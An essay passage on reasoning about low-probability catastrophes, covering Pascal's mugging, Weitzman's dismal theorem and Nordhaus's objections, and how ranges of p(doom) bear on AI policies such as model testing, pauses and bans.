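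One solution is to put a limit on utility, the measure of how good an outcome is. Pascal tells the mugger that his utility has no limit. If nothing could be worth more to him than a trillion happy days, the mugger's promise would be worth at most a ten-thousandth of a day. But with a limit, extra lives count for almost nothing once the total is near it, however many are added. Someone also has to choose the limit, and Pascal would still pay if he set it at a quintillion days.

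People could also ignore very small probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that there may be a principled reason to do this, although the cutoff is still somewhat arbitrary. Whether a risk falls below the cutoff can depend on how people divide it up. Suppose they ignore anything below one in a million, and a one in 1,000 risk of disaster consists of 2,000 separate routes with a probability of one in 2 million each. They would ignore every route, and therefore the whole risk. Similarly, 2,000 researchers who could each reduce the risk by one in 2 million would all conclude that their work was pointless, although together they could achieve Gowers's 0.1 points.

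The remaining solution is to lower the prior as the claimed stakes rise. Pascal does this early in the dialogue, when he gives a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger will return 100 livres but a much lower chance that he will return 20,000. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits Robin Hanson with a general version called the leverage penalty. It sets a person's prior that they alone can decide the fate of N people at roughly 1/N, since few people can be in that position. The expected number of people at stake then stops growing as the mugger names larger numbers.

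This rule can make people dismiss real dangers. Suppose an astronomer finds an asteroid on course to wipe out humanity, and 10³⁰ future people depend on the warning. With a prior of one in 10³⁰, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 billion would still leave the astronomer almost certain that the danger wasn't real. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might exclude hypotheses that are probable enough to act on. In his original post, he also considered penalizing hypotheses that take a lot of computing power to simulate, but noticed that this would favor the theory that galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop.

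### Why 10% isn't automatically different

People who warn about AI often reply that their argument isn't a mugging, because 1% and 10% are not tiny probabilities. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) likewise calls the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster "very far from tiny".

That is true of the claimed probabilities, but critics dispute them. A mugger could also claim a 10% chance that he had magic powers, and Pascal would be right to ask for evidence. The reply is therefore only as good as the evidence for the 10% figure, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider no better than a guess. Critics who dismiss AI warnings as Pascal's mugging also assume what they need to prove, that the probability is tiny. Even Fodor's 0.05% is one in 2,000, about 5 trillion times the probability that Pascal gives the mugger.

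The comparison with the mugging is more reasonable for a single donor than for a government. A donor who accepts a p(doom) of 10% might still have only a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction. A treaty between the largest countries could plausibly change the risk by far more than that.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have argued about a similar problem in climate policy, where the potential damage can grow faster than its probability falls. Martin Weitzman proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper limit, however much evidence people collect. He called this result the dismal theorem.

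Weitzman compares the present with a time about two centuries from now. C is what people will then have left to consume after climate damage, as a multiple of today's consumption. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people, and Weitzman sets its value at C^(−η), where η measures how much people dislike risk. He considers 2 a plausible value for η, which makes an extra unit worth four times as much to people who consume half as much.

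Let Y be the natural logarithm of C, so that a very negative Y means disaster. The amount that people today should give up to provide one certain extra unit in the future is

E[M] = β × E[e^(−ηY)],

where E means the expected value and β is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future.

If Y follows a bell curve whose spread people know, the result is finite, because as disasters get worse, their probability falls faster than the value of an extra unit rises. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, n. Weitzman starts with a prior for the spread s that is proportional to s^(−k), and updates it by Bayes' rule. Because the spread could still be much larger than the observations suggest, people have to average over many possible bell curves. The average has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls only in proportion to |Y|^(−(n+k)).

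Suppose n + k is 10. Ten halvings of consumption leave people with about a thousandth of what they have today, and twenty leave them with about a millionth. Far enough into the tail, doubling the number of halvings makes the disaster about 1,000 times less likely (2¹⁰). But going from ten halvings to twenty makes an extra unit of consumption about a million times more valuable (4¹⁰), so the worse disaster adds about 1,000 times as much to the expected value. Going from twenty to forty makes an extra unit about a trillion times more valuable, while the probability again falls only about 1,000 times, so the expected value grows without limit. More data raises n + k, but the same growth then starts further into the tail.

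Weitzman keeps the amount society should pay finite by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum, which he links to how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. If a life is worth 100 times a person's consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level, and an extra unit of consumption at that minimum is worth about 10,000 times what it is worth today. If a life is worth 1,000 times a person's consumption, the minimum is about 0.1%, and an extra unit is worth about a million times today's value. Nobody knows the right figure for the survival of civilization, so the finite answer can still vary enormously.

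Weitzman acknowledges in a footnote that the result would be finite if the prior for a large spread s fell faster than any power of s. But its size would then depend heavily on that prior, which the data can hardly correct because most observations come from the middle of the distribution, not from disasters.

To show that the problem is practical, Weitzman used 22 studies of how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. He read them as giving roughly a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. He then allowed for gases that thawing ground would release. The warming in °C is 1.2/(1 − g), where g measures how strongly warming reinforces itself. At 10°C, g is 0.88, and adding 0.067 for the thawing ground raises the warming to 22.6°C. Weitzman estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C after about 200 years, and called these "unbelievably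 crude ballpark estimates".

Someone could accept the whole theorem and still give a collapse of civilization a probability of one in a million, so the theorem is poor evidence that Bayesian reasoning makes people predict catastrophe too confidently. It is good evidence that Bayesian reasoning can let a very unlikely disaster dominate a decision.

### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions, and he developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The theorem depends mainly on the assumptions that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, and that the probability distribution has a fat enough tail near zero consumption.

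Nordhaus argues against the first assumption by imagining an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay whether the chance of impact is one in 10 billion or one in 10^1,000,000. He thinks it is more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, which is the same solution as limiting Pascal's utility.

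For the second assumption, Nordhaus uses a simpler model in which the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to C^k, where this k describes the tail itself. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite as long as η is less than k + 1. He estimated k from past economic disasters, mostly ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got values between about 2.3 and 4.5. With k = 3, the theorem would require η to be at least 4, twice Weitzman's value. But these disasters hit individual countries, such as Liberia, that could still trade with the rest of the world or get help from it, so they are weak evidence about a collapse that affects every country at once.

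Nordhaus also argues that the warming carbon dioxide can cause has a limit. Antarctic ice cores show that carbon dioxide and temperature rose and fell together over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, this correlation exaggerates the effect of the gas and gives an upper limit of about 11°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Nordhaus suggests a cutoff of about 12°C. Weitzman had already answered that a limit on temperature would not solve the problem, because the damage from extreme warming would still be unknown.

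They also disagreed about how to combine the 22 studies. Weitzman had averaged the studies' upper 5% limits. Nordhaus considered this a mistake because it gives imprecise studies as much influence as precise ones. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepted that the right method was unclear, but said that even a 2% chance of more than 6.4°C would disturb him. He added that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate models. If that function is unreliable for disasters, the case for gradual emissions cuts based on those models is doubtful too.

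Nordhaus's most useful objection for decision-makers is that the theorem doesn't include policies. A danger can have an unlimited expected loss even if nobody can reduce it. He points out that if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies. Similarly, if someone has a high p(doom) because they think companies will build dangerous AI whatever governments do, that belief gives them no reason to support a treaty.

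### When a warning deserves attention

Price argues that a warning can deserve attention even if it is probably wrong. The more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In 1986, for example, engineers warned that cold weather could damage the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s rockets. Managers overruled them, the seals failed, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

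Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard for AI. About one flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and he thinks we should accept no higher risk of human extinction. Even that risk would mean about 820 expected deaths. He concludes that the burden of proof is on people who want to dismiss the danger. He wrote the article partly in response to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that described talk of extinction by AI as fearmongering.

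Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want governments to restrict AI. They and Price can both be right, because investigating a danger requires less evidence than limiting people's freedom. A hospital should examine everyone who might be having a heart attack, but it shouldn't operate on all of them. Price's standard is also too strict to help people choose which dangers to investigate, since hardly anyone could show that a new technology has less than a one in 10 million chance of causing extinction. He recommends relying on the expertise of the people giving the warning, but experts on AI disagree about the danger.

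In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander criticizes a different way of dismissing warnings, which is to argue that everything will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of this fallacy. Cowen had written that nobody could foresee the effects of fire or the printing press, and that extinction by AI was only one of many distant possibilities. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship on its way to Earth. The aliens might want to trade, study humans, convert them to a religion or kill them. Listing 100 such possibilities wouldn't make the chance of death 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely and the list could always be longer.

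Alexander is right that ignorance isn't evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger either. The starship in his example is alarming because of what people would already know about it, including that its builders had far better technology than humans. Cowen also has a better argument than the one Alexander attacks. He thinks people who keep imagining possible futures become too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt. He adds that using fire was a good decision despite its dangers, which is a reason to count a new technology's benefits as well as its risks.

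Precautions can also do harm. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. To make up for this, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.007 percentage points. But a delay could also increase the risk, for instance if careful companies stopped work and careless ones continued.

Price's principle also applies to precautions that could go disastrously wrong. Enforcing a worldwide ban on advanced AI might require surveillance that a dictator could use to stay in power permanently, which could be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Advanced AI and permanent dictatorship would then both deserve attention under Price's low bar, but they support opposite policies. Choosing a policy requires some view of which danger is more likely.

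### Using a range instead of one number

Someone who thinks any single p(doom) is arbitrary can give a range. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability, meaning a set of credences, each of which the person updates by Bayes' rule. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 would change a range of 0.1% to 10% into one of about 0.5% to 36%, so new evidence can widen the range in percentage points.

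A range avoids false precision, but people still have to defend its limits. This range excludes both Fodor's 0.05% and the 95% that Shendruk attributes to Yudkowsky. Using a range doesn't solve the problem of Pascal's mugger, who can raise his promise until paying him has the higher expected value even at the lowest probability in the range, provided that probability is above zero.

The table compares four policies with invented costs and effects. Preventing certain extinction would be worth $8.2 quadrillion at $1 million per life, counting only people alive today. A policy's value is that amount multiplied by p(doom) and by the share of the risk the policy removes. The break-even p(doom) is the probability at which the policy's value equals its cost.

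| Invented policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Value at 0.1% | Value at 10% | Break-even p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of the most capable AI models | $1 billion | 1% | $82 billion | $8.2 trillion | 0.0012% |
| A one-year pause in training larger models | $1 trillion | 5% | $410 billion | $41 trillion | 0.24% |
| A ban lasting several decades | $100 trillion | 50% | $4.1 trillion | $410 trillion | 2.4% |
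| A permanent ban | $1 quadrillion | 90% | $7.4 trillion | $740 trillion | 14% |

The tests are worthwhile at any probability in the range, and even at Fodor's 0.05%. The permanent ban isn't worthwhile anywhere in the range. Whether the pause and the long ban are worthwhile depends on the exact figure. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the pause is worthwhile but the long ban isn't, while at the AI experts' 3%, both are.

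These results also depend on how well each policy works, which may be as uncertain as p(doom). If the tests removed only 0.001% of the risk, their break-even point would rise from 0.0012% to 1.2%, and the case for them would also depend on the exact p(doom). Counting a thousand future lives for every person alive today would lower the permanent ban's break-even point to 0.014%. But the calculation would then also have to count any benefits AI might have brought those future people.

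When a policy is worthwhile at one end of the range but not at the other, people need a further rule for deciding whether to adopt it. One rule is to act only if the policy is worthwhile at every probability in the range. This in effect bases the decision on the lowest estimate, and it rules out both the pause and the long ban.

Another rule is to minimize the largest possible regret. If p(doom) is 0.1%, the pause costs $590 billion more than it is worth, but if p(doom) is 10%, forgoing the pause loses a net benefit of $40 trillion. The rule therefore favors the pause, and it favors the long ban for the same reason. Its result depends heavily on the highest estimate, and if the range extended to 95%, it would support even the permanent ban. Replacing one number with a range doesn't settle the argument about expensive policies, because people can disagree about the limits of the range and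 the rule for using it.

Governments can avoid some of this disagreement by choosing policies that do well across the range. These include cheap policies, reversible ones, and ones that would be useful even if AI never threatened extinction, such as protecting AI companies from hackers. Preparing for a pause, for instance by working out how to verify that companies have stopped training, would probably cost much less than pausing now.

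Research can also help people decide about costlier policies. Suppose 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure. By the table's numbers, the long ban would be worth its cost on average, but there would be a 50% chance that it wasted about $96 trillion. Finding out the right figure beforehand would be worth half that amount, or $48 trillion. Real research would reveal much less. Even one of the best questions from the 2023 study of skeptics and worried participants would probably have removed only about a twentieth of their disagreement. Waiting for better evidence also makes sense only if it arrives before the danger does, and forecasters disagree about whether it will.
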